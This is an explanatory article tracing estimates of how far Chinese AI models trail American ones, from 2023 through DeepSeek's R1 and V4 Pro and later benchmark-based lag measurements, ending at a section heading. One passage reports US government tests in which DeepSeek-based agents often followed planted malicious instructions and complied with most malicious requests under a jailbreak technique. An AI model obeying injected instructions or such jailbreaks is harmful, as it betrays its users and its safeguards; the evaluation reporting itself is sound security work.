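# How far Chinese AI models trail American ones: assessments from 2023 to DeepSeek and after

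## How far behind did Chinese AI seem in 2023, and why did it matter?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems learn from very large collections of text to write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, analysts, executives and officials have disagreed about the lag, which is how long the best Chinese model takes to match the best American one in capability. People in Washington cite the lag when they argue over AI regulation, chip sales to China and how fast American companies should move. In June 2023 three researchers estimated that the lag was years long. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American one, and many observers concluded that the gap had nearly closed.

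### The dispute in Washington

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called for AI regulation in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he proposed an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability, safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, and audits by independent experts. When Senator Peter Welch asked what dangers such an agency might bring, Altman answered that it could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also warned against burdening small companies with rules that only large ones could bear.

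Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI prepares training data for AI developers and holds US government contracts, described the danger more sharply. Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington's AI whisperer* (2023) described his growing influence on how regulators saw the industry. In May he called the American position "relatively precarious" and said the country had to move fastest. In June, Bloomberg reported, he said "We're risking America falling behind" at his company's summit for officials, and cited at least $1.6 billion that China's military had invested in AI in 2020. That spending is weak evidence of how good Chinese models were.

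Elon Musk and other technology figures called for a six-month halt to the development of advanced AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, replied that a pause would "simply benefit China", as Prakash reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (2023). He also opposed early government regulation, but for a different reason. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible.

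A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model processes information. Training compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, which depends on the number and quality of the developer's chips. The US has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022, and has since revised those controls. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Other developers keep their parameters private and sell access to the model.

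### "Years, not months"

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding answered the warnings in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 2 June 2023. They argued that Chinese language models were well behind, that conditions in China would make it hard to catch up, and that fear of China should therefore not keep the United States from regulating AI. Ding and Xiao (2023) had made many of the same points in more detail two months earlier in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*.

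The estimate came from conversations with Chinese AI researchers, who told the authors that Chinese models were "at least two or three years" behind the best American ones, and perhaps more. The article does not say how many researchers there were or where they worked, and it does not define "behind". The word could mean a backward-looking lag, which is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now, or a forward-looking lag, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. A forward-looking lag is always a forecast.

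The authors also cited Chinese projects that had looked better than they were. WuDao 2.0, which the state-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in 2021, supposedly had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. But WuDao 2.0 was a series of models, and Ding and Xiao list the largest version of its main language model at 198 billion parameters. They found no paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter system. A high count would have proved little anyway, because extra parameters help only if data and computing power grow with them.

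Baidu, the Chinese search company, launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, showing only prerecorded examples. The launch cost Baidu $3 billion in market value, according to Prakash, and users later found that the chatbot struggled with basic mathematics and translation. Another embarrassment for Chinese AI had come in 2022, when a Google researcher discovered large plagiarised sections in a 200-page research review from the Beijing Academy with nearly a hundred co-authors.

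Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. Ernie Bot is fair evidence that one of China's largest technology companies had no match for ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. WuDao 2.0 shows that headlines about a model can mislead. The plagiarism suggests haste and poor supervision at one institute, but it is little evidence of how good anyone's models were. None of these cases is enough to estimate the gap in years.

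### The study behind the chip counts

The article's most systematic evidence is a hardware count, in which 17 Chinese models used chips from the California company Nvidia and only three used Chinese-made chips. The numbers fit Ding and Xiao's study of 26 models from 2020 to 2022, which they chose as the most significant by parameter count and training compute. The sample includes image and video systems as well as language models. Ding and Xiao read the technical papers and announcements, interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs and followed the discussion on Chinese social media. They list Nvidia chips for 16 models in their table and add Alibaba's PLUG in the text. Three models ran only on Chinese processors, and Ding and Xiao name no chip maker for the other six.

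The count gives equal weight to projects of very different sizes. One of the 26, ConSERT, took a few minutes to train on a single Nvidia chip, while Huawei's PanGu-α used 2,048 of Huawei's own processors. Only four of the models came out after the export controls began. The figures therefore show how heavily Chinese labs relied on American chips while they could still buy them, but not how the labs would manage without them.

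Training compute is a better measure of the lag. The study's figures are in petaFLOP/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, took about 3,650. Yuan 1.0, from the Chinese server maker Inspur, took 4,095 in October 2021, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan took about 3,634 that December. Chinese companies had therefore matched GPT-3's compute after 17 to 19 months. Other Chinese models used far less. For example, Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α at 796, although it had more parameters than GPT-3.

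Ding and Xiao concluded in April that the best Chinese models performed "not far behind" the West's. They relied partly on parameter counts, which they called a rough proxy, and partly on English-language benchmarks, including one on which Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the June article's estimate of "years, not months". In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from the same month as the article, Ding gave another estimate, saying that Chinese labs had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on various benchmarks.

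The figures can be at least partly reconciled. If Chinese labs matched GPT-3 after eighteen months but had matched nothing newer by June 2023, their lag at that point, measured by the age of the newest American model they had matched, would have been three years. Ding had some grounds for this view. He attributed the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT largely to InstructGPT, OpenAI's technique for improving a model's answers with human feedback, and he had seen nothing like it in the 26 Chinese models, though he allowed that he might have missed something more recent. On this reading, two or three years was a defensible estimate, but no published measurement supported it.

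### Why the authors expected the lag to last

Toner, Xiao and Ding compared Chinese labs to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. The labs reproduced and adjusted research from abroad, so China's progress would probably slow if innovation slowed elsewhere. In his interview, Ding said labs at Alibaba and Tencent worked this way because they had commercial targets to meet and could justify a large project only after OpenAI or Google's DeepMind had shown that it would work.

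Chips were another obstacle, because Chinese factories could make only processors several generations old, although Chinese groups could still legally rent advanced American ones from cloud providers. Censorship also made development harder, because users can raise any topic with a chatbot and developers had only crude ways to keep it off forbidden ones. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Rules in force since January 2023 required providers to "dispel rumors" that their systems spread, and draft rules from April would have made developers verify that their training data was true.

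The draft regulation was the weakest part of this argument. Ding himself expected the government to soften it, and in 2024 he confirmed in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that it had relaxed some provisions. Still, regulation did hold Chinese companies back for a time. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes their late start to heavy state requirements. The first eight approved models, including Ernie Bot, reached the public only in August 2023. The list of approved models later grew to 117.

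### The case that China was winning

The Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (August 2020) stated the opposing view more fully than the remarks of May 2023. In it, Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military uses of AI, on course to overtake the United States within a decade. They pointed out that China had filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018, trained almost three times as many computer scientists each year (185,000 against 65,000) and owned 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, against 116 in the United States. Chinese teams had also taken the top five places in an international facial recognition contest.

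These indicators cover resources, and applications such as surveillance and mobile payment in which China was strong, but none of them measures a language model. Allison and Schmidt also held that brain power mattered more than computing power in AI, which fits poorly with models that need thousands of advanced chips. Their forecast was more careful than their title. They expected China to win through its mass of data if the next decade depended on applying known methods. They gave the United States the advantage if progress depended on breakthroughs, and ChatGPT looks like one.

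Schmidt had a poor record as a forecaster. In 2017 he predicted that China would catch up by 2020, as Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding noted in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*. Ding later objected that assessments like Schmidt's count inventions but neglect how widely an economy uses them. Still, a pool of talent and a determined government affect whether a country can catch up, and the poor quality of Chinese chatbots in one spring does not refute that part of the case.

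### How much of the argument depends on the lag

Toner, Xiao and Ding presented the size of the lag, its causes and the case for regulation as one argument, but any of the three could be wrong while the others were right. Their estimate of the lag at the time could be correct even if they had misjudged the causes. It would then be a poor guide to the future, because if chips and censorship were not holding Chinese labs back, a lag of three years could shrink fast.

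The causes are compatible with a much shorter lag. A cyclist in a slipstream rides close behind the leader, so the comparison suggests why Chinese labs might not overtake American ones but hardly explains why they would be years behind.

Microsoft supported regulation even though its president, Brad Smith, believed the lag was short. In April 2023 he said the gap was "almost always measured in months, not years" and counted the Beijing Academy among the three leaders in the field (Li, *Microsoft President*, 2023). A month later Microsoft called for a new US agency to oversee advanced AI (Kahn, *Microsoft*, 2023). The *Foreign Affairs* article also gave reasons for regulation that did not depend on the lag: AI systems were already doing harm, China regulated its developers more strictly than the United States did, and American AI companies were asking for rules. The last reason had weakened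 by May 2025, when Altman told senators that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time" and that regulation must not "slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

The authors' assurance that American policymakers were acting from "a position of strength" depends on a long Chinese lag. A rule that delayed American developers by six months would leave most of a three-year lead intact, but it might erase a six-month lead unless Chinese developers slowed down as well. The authors doubted that regulation would slow innovation at all, but they did not estimate the delay from any particular rule.

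They closed with the Cold War, when American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist. Ding told Costigan, in *The U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*, that the missile scare had led to wasted money and an arms race. The precedent is a good reason to check alarming estimates, but it doesn't show whether those of 2023 were wrong, and the authors acknowledged that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". A year later Ding reported that some Chinese models were scoring above their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks.

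## What did DeepSeek show in January 2025, and how was it read?

DeepSeek was about a year and a half old and little known outside the field when it released the two models that changed the debate. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made his name with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview he gave in July 2024, High-Flyer funded the company and had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. It published the parameters of both.

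### What V3 cost

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek divided much of the network into small "experts" and sent each token to only a few of them, which reduces computation. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, training took about 38,000 petaFLOP/s-days, roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

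DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and published the hours for each stage in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training on examples and feedback | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

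The widely quoted $5.6 million is the number of chip-hours in DeepSeek's final training run multiplied by an assumed rental price, not a record of what the company spent. The reported hours are plausible. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) calculated that the company's methods could reach the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, but could not confirm that DeepSeek had used those chips.

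DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and test runs from its cost figure. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told Congress that hundreds of experiments had come before the final run. Heim and Huang, two analysts who study computing power, noted that the figure also omits staff, data and infrastructure. Many press reports ignored these omissions. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, put the cost at 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent developing its reasoning model, o1. This compares a single training run with the development of a whole product.

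### How R1 learned to reason

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with an experimental version called R1-Zero. They took the base version of V3 and gave it no worked solutions to copy. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, and wrote 16 answers to each.
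2. A program checked the answers, by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running computer code on test cases. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did setting out the reasoning in the required format.
3. The program compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question. It subtracted the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation.
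4. Training then made the answers with positive results more likely and the others less likely. It capped the size of each change and penalised the model for drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn one point each, ignoring format, then each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the method needs hard questions that the model sometimes gets right.

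Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it checked its own work more often. DeepSeek had not taught it to do so at this stage, though V3's training data contained a lot of worked reasoning, and some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

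R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the team started again from the base model with a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct pieces of reasoning, added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained the base model on both. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. In a revised version of their paper, the team reported that all this took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000 at the same rental rate, about 5% of the figure for V3.

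Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1 on ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
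| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| DROP | Reading and reasoning | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 each led on five tests. R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answers, and well behind on factual recall. The comparison is inexact because DeepSeek's team had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. Some outside support came on 24 January, when R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two unnamed models.

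OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so R1 came about four months after the first public model of its kind.

### The reaction of 27 January

By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, cutting its value by about $600 billion, and the Nasdaq dropped more than 3%. McKenna also recorded a 20% fall at the power company Constellation Energy. Investors evidently feared that good models would need fewer chips and less electricity. That fear was about cost, and it would have made as much sense if an American company had published V3.

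The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's success "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space. President Trump told House Republicans that it should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, but he also welcomed cheaper methods, which he hoped American companies could use instead of "spending billions and billions", as Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expected demand for AI to grow as it became cheaper. Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases.

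### Had China caught up in spite of the export controls?

Many commentators concluded that the gap had closed and that the controls had failed. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, noted that R1 was the first model to match o1 publicly, ahead of anything from Anthropic, Google's DeepMind or Meta. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* reported that three other Chinese labs announced models at about the same time that they claimed could match o1 on key benchmarks. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further, arguing that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to economise. Liang's interview lends this some support, since he said DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from limited resources.

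Matching o1 did not mean matching the best American models, because, as Heim and Huang pointed out, OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest capabilities private. Chinese companies publish theirs, so comparing public models can make the lag look shorter than it is. Ball thought R1 exposed weaknesses in American AI policy but did not invalidate the export controls. Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China, but rejected the claim that high performance no longer needed large numbers of advanced chips.

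The argument that scarcity helped China is also incomplete, because a lab that learns to do more with each chip still gains from having more chips. Heim and Huang wrote that greater efficiency lets smaller developers reach a given capability and lets the owners of large clusters build something better. They were glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's latest chips.

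### Chips bought before the rules tightened

Heim and Huang's main objection was about timing. The first controls, in October 2022, limited sales of Nvidia's best chip, the H100. Nvidia then designed the H800 to comply, and it performed about as well for DeepSeek's purposes. The Commerce Department didn't ban the H800 until October 2023, although officials had recognised the mistake within a month of issuing the first rules, according to a commentary in The Wire China. If they had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has 6.7 times less computational performance than the H100.

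On this account, V3 was a product of the loophole, and the controls had not yet had time to work. Heim and Huang expected the controls to matter when Chinese companies had to replace or enlarge data centres holding tens of thousands of chips, while American companies built centres with hundreds of thousands. They also expected the chip shortage to limit how many people Chinese companies could serve, because AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their computing power to run models for users.

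The argument that export controls need time to work can excuse almost any failure unless it comes with a prediction. Heim made one in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), forecasting that Chinese models would probably equal American ones within the year and that the American advantage would lie in the total stock of chips. This concedes much of the first reading, because it gives up the claim that controls would keep China's best model behind. The purpose of the controls becomes limiting how widely China can use such models.

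China also obtained restricted chips despite the export controls. Heim and Huang acknowledged credible reports of large-scale smuggling, and The Wire China's commentary mentions hundreds of thousands of restricted chip components that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for Huawei. China's own factories were a poor substitute at the time. CSIS estimated that about 20% of the advanced chips made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC were usable, though the Financial Times had reported 40% for Huawei's AI chips, as Fortune (2025) noted.

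### Amodei's case that V3 was on trend

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by Dario Amodei, was the most detailed reply to the panic. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek. He considered V3 the real achievement and praised its engineering, but denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's", and that it was still better than V3 in many tests. In his view, V3 came close to "US models 7-10 months older" at a considerably lower cost.

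He then estimated how much cheaper V3 should have been than Sonnet. He guessed that the cost of a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year, so a model equal to Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, which he estimated should halve the cost again. On that trend, V3 should have cost about eight times less than Sonnet. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, so V3 was on trend if Sonnet had cost that much, and behind the trend if Sonnet had cost less.

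The calculation accounts for V3's price without any special explanation, but all three inputs are Amodei's own estimates. DeepSeek's test results for the two models were more mixed. V3 beat the October 2024 version of Sonnet on the AIME, 39.2% to 16.0%, but Sonnet was better at repairing real software, 50.8% to 42.0%. If Amodei was right that V3 had only come close to Sonnet, then V3 lagged by at least seven to ten months.

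He thought R1 was less impressive. American and Chinese labs had only just begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, so spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could therefore catch up cheaply for a time. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass as the leaders spent hundreds of millions and then billions. The $294,000 that Guo and colleagues later reported fits his guess that R1 was very cheap to make from V3. If he was right about the crossover, R1's tie with o1 was weak evidence that DeepSeek could keep up.

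Amodei wanted tighter export controls on chips, including a ban on the H20. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected American companies to have those chips. If China had them too, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead. If it did not, the United States and its allies would be ahead for a time, and might make the lead last by using AI to build better AI. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion, so DeepSeek's success did not suggest that controls would fail to keep millions of chips out of China.

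This case depends on Amodei's forecast of how many chips such AI would need, and he claimed only that the lead might last. It also depends on how many chips DeepSeek had. Amodei relied on reports that it had 50,000 chips from the same Nvidia generation as the H100. He guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many, and concluded that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than they were. This explains how DeepSeek could build a good model. But if the controls barely constrained DeepSeek, they can't have done much to keep it behind.

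### Liang's view of the gap

In his July 2024 interview, Liang mentioned the common estimate that China was one or two years behind, but said "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". He judged that the best Chinese labs needed twice the computing power because their model designs and training were less efficient, and twice as much again because they made poorer use of data. Heim and Huang cited the resulting factor of four as a compute disadvantage, but Liang was describing a gap in know-how, and V3 is evidence that DeepSeek had closed at least part of it. Liang discussed chips separately, saying that money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

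Two years later, Liang reportedly gave chips even more weight. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* described minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, which neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed. According to the minutes, DeepSeek put itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, and Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. The company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

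If the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 such chips shortly before, which is hard to reconcile with the 50,000 that Amodei cited for January 2025. DeepSeek would then have been far more constrained than he supposed, which would strengthen both the claim that it achieved a lot with little and Heim and Huang's claim that the controls would have more effect over time. But in an unofficial transcript published by The Low Down, apparently of the same meeting, Liang blamed part of the gap on a shortage of high-quality labelled data, which he said would take time to fix and did not depend on money or chips.

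### Had observers underrated China?

Others concluded that observers had underestimated China. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* argued that China's technology sector, most of it privately led and funded, was far more dynamic than people in the West believed. The LessWrong post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI* collected confident predictions by people worried about AI risk, including Connor Leahy's remark that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries. It complained that few of these people had admitted their mistake.

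Leahy replied that he had described the situation two years earlier, when only American companies were racing. Another commenter argued that the main predictions still held, since China did lack computing power and was following fast, as everyone had expected, though it's doubtful that everyone had expected this. Both Western and Chinese observers had overlooked DeepSeek. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote that China's own AI community had rarely mentioned the company before December 2024.

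DeepSeek is a counterexample to the 2023 article by Toner, Xiao and Ding, which expected conditions in China to make catching up difficult. Ding had attributed imitation to the commercial targets that large companies had to meet, but Liang had a hedge fund's money and no plans for consumer products. He said that the team behind V3's predecessor had all trained in China. Censorship also proved a smaller obstacle than expected. DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss Tiananmen, but mathematics answers can be marked automatically without involving politics. Other parts of the article hold up better. R1 came 19 months later, so it can't show that the estimated gap of two or three years was wrong for June 2023. The article's comparison to a cyclist in a slipstream also still fits, as R1 followed o1 by a few months.

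### The US government's tests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation body, published its own comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and the newer V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance, included private ones that developers could not have trained on. The main results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

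The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Guo and colleagues had named software engineering as a weakness of R1, explaining that they had done little reinforcement learning on it because the tests take so long. The result is also what one would expect from Amodei's "crossover point", but it cannot show whether DeepSeek fell behind because it lacked chips, data or experience.

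Despite DeepSeek's reputation for cheapness, CAISI also found that one of the American models cost 35% less on average to reach a similar level of performance. The differences in security were much wider. When CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as those built on leading American models. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

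Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of his department, which has a stake in that conclusion, and the security results don't measure how capable the models are. The performance results are better evidence, especially those from private tests, but they measure the share of tasks solved, not how many months DeepSeek would need to catch up. Developers were still interested in DeepSeek's models, whose downloads from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

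## How many months behind are Chinese models when the lag is measured?

To express a lag in months, an evaluator has to place models from different years on one scale and then choose a rule for comparing their dates. Both steps affect the result. A single benchmark can't serve as the scale, because the best models soon answer nearly every question on it correctly.

### Epoch AI's record, 2023 to 2025

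Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index relies on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. An independent analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explained that each benchmark gets two numbers: a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

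σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Epoch looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once, so it can compare two models that never took the same test.

Epoch AI turns these abilities into a lag in four steps:

1. It lists the models that had their country's highest ECI when they came out, leaving out the first on each list.
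2. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far.
3. It finds the last leading American model that was no better, counting scores within one point as equal.
4. It counts the time since that model's release.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

The 14-month lag is measured from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 scores 125.76, and the first Chinese model to match it was DeepSeek-V2 (125.54), in May 2024. Epoch refits the scale as new results arrive, so these scores and those for R1 below all come from one version of its table.

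In June 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding claimed that Chinese models were "years, not months" behind. China was then eleven months from matching the best American model, so two or three years was too long as an estimate of how long it would take to catch up. It is harder to check whether Chinese models had only reached the level of American models from two or three years earlier, because Epoch's record begins in 2023. The nearest evidence is from that November, when Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, scored 117.26. That was about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo (116.62), which Epoch dates to ChatGPT's launch eleven months earlier. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so they suggest that two or three years was too long by this measure as well, but don't rule it out.

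The lag was longest in this period partly because GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. If Epoch had counted from the day a better American model replaced GPT-4, the lag in May 2024 would have been two or three months instead of 14.

DeepSeek's R1 also shows how much the measured lag depends on the rule. It scored 139.33 and came out on 20 January 2025. The last leading American model that scored no higher was o1-mini (136.44), from September 2024, so R1 lagged by a little over four months under Epoch's rule. Counting from the first American model to score higher, the full o1 (142.28) from early December, gives a lag of a month and a half. A straight line between those two American scores crosses 139.33 in late October, which gives almost three months.

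The lag is longer when measured forward from o1. No Chinese model came within a point of o1 until R1's update of 28 May 2025, which scored 141.75. That was four months after the original R1 and almost six months after o1. No Chinese model reached o1's full score until July.

Epoch's average also includes the time between releases. By its rule, the lag was four months on the day R1 appeared, but it had reached eight and a half months by the day before the update because the best Chinese score had hardly risen. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old, so the lag was again above its average.

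### CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4

CAISI, the US government's AI evaluator, did not at first report lags in months. When it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, it called the model China's most capable but still behind the leading American ones. Judging by the scores, the lag varied by subject. K2 Thinking scored 56.2% on repairs to real software, against 66.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4, which was then more than five months old. On one set of competition mathematics problems it scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5, which was three months old.

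For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, CAISI (2026) put everything on one scale. It also used item response theory, but on individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and without slopes. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ).

If a model's ability, θᵢ, equals a task's difficulty, δⱼ, its chance of success is 50%. The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, gave equal weight to five subject areas, and set the scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success.

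CAISI gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. A 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 had 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro's nearest American equivalent was GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI also fitted trend lines to each country's leading models, and the American line ran about eight months ahead. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

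CAISI's scores outside cybersecurity show where the two accounts part.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software | Private | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 81% | 74% | 7 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Public | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
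| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79% | 74% | 5 points |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 97% | 3 points |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99% | 96% | 3 points |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 96% | None |

V4 Pro was far behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but it was within seven points on every public test in the table. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro on public questions or on very similar material. The mathematics tests are also too easy to separate the two models. Easy tests can't be the whole explanation, though, because V4 Pro also came close to GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.5 was well short of full marks.

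The Commerce Department's stake in the outcome is again a reason for caution. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, published its formula, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that an agency trying to belittle DeepSeek would be unlikely to publish.

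Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself. But ARC-AGI-2 comes from an independent foundation, and V4 Pro trailed by almost as much there.

The weighting is harder to defend. Abstract reasoning counts for a fifth of the total, and V4 Pro's result there came from ARC-AGI-2 alone. Other weights would give a different lag, and nothing in the method shows that these are right. The formula also gives each model a single ability score, so the eight-month lag is an average over very uneven results. V4 Pro was nearly level in competition mathematics but far behind in rewriting software.

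### GLM-5.2 and the British tests

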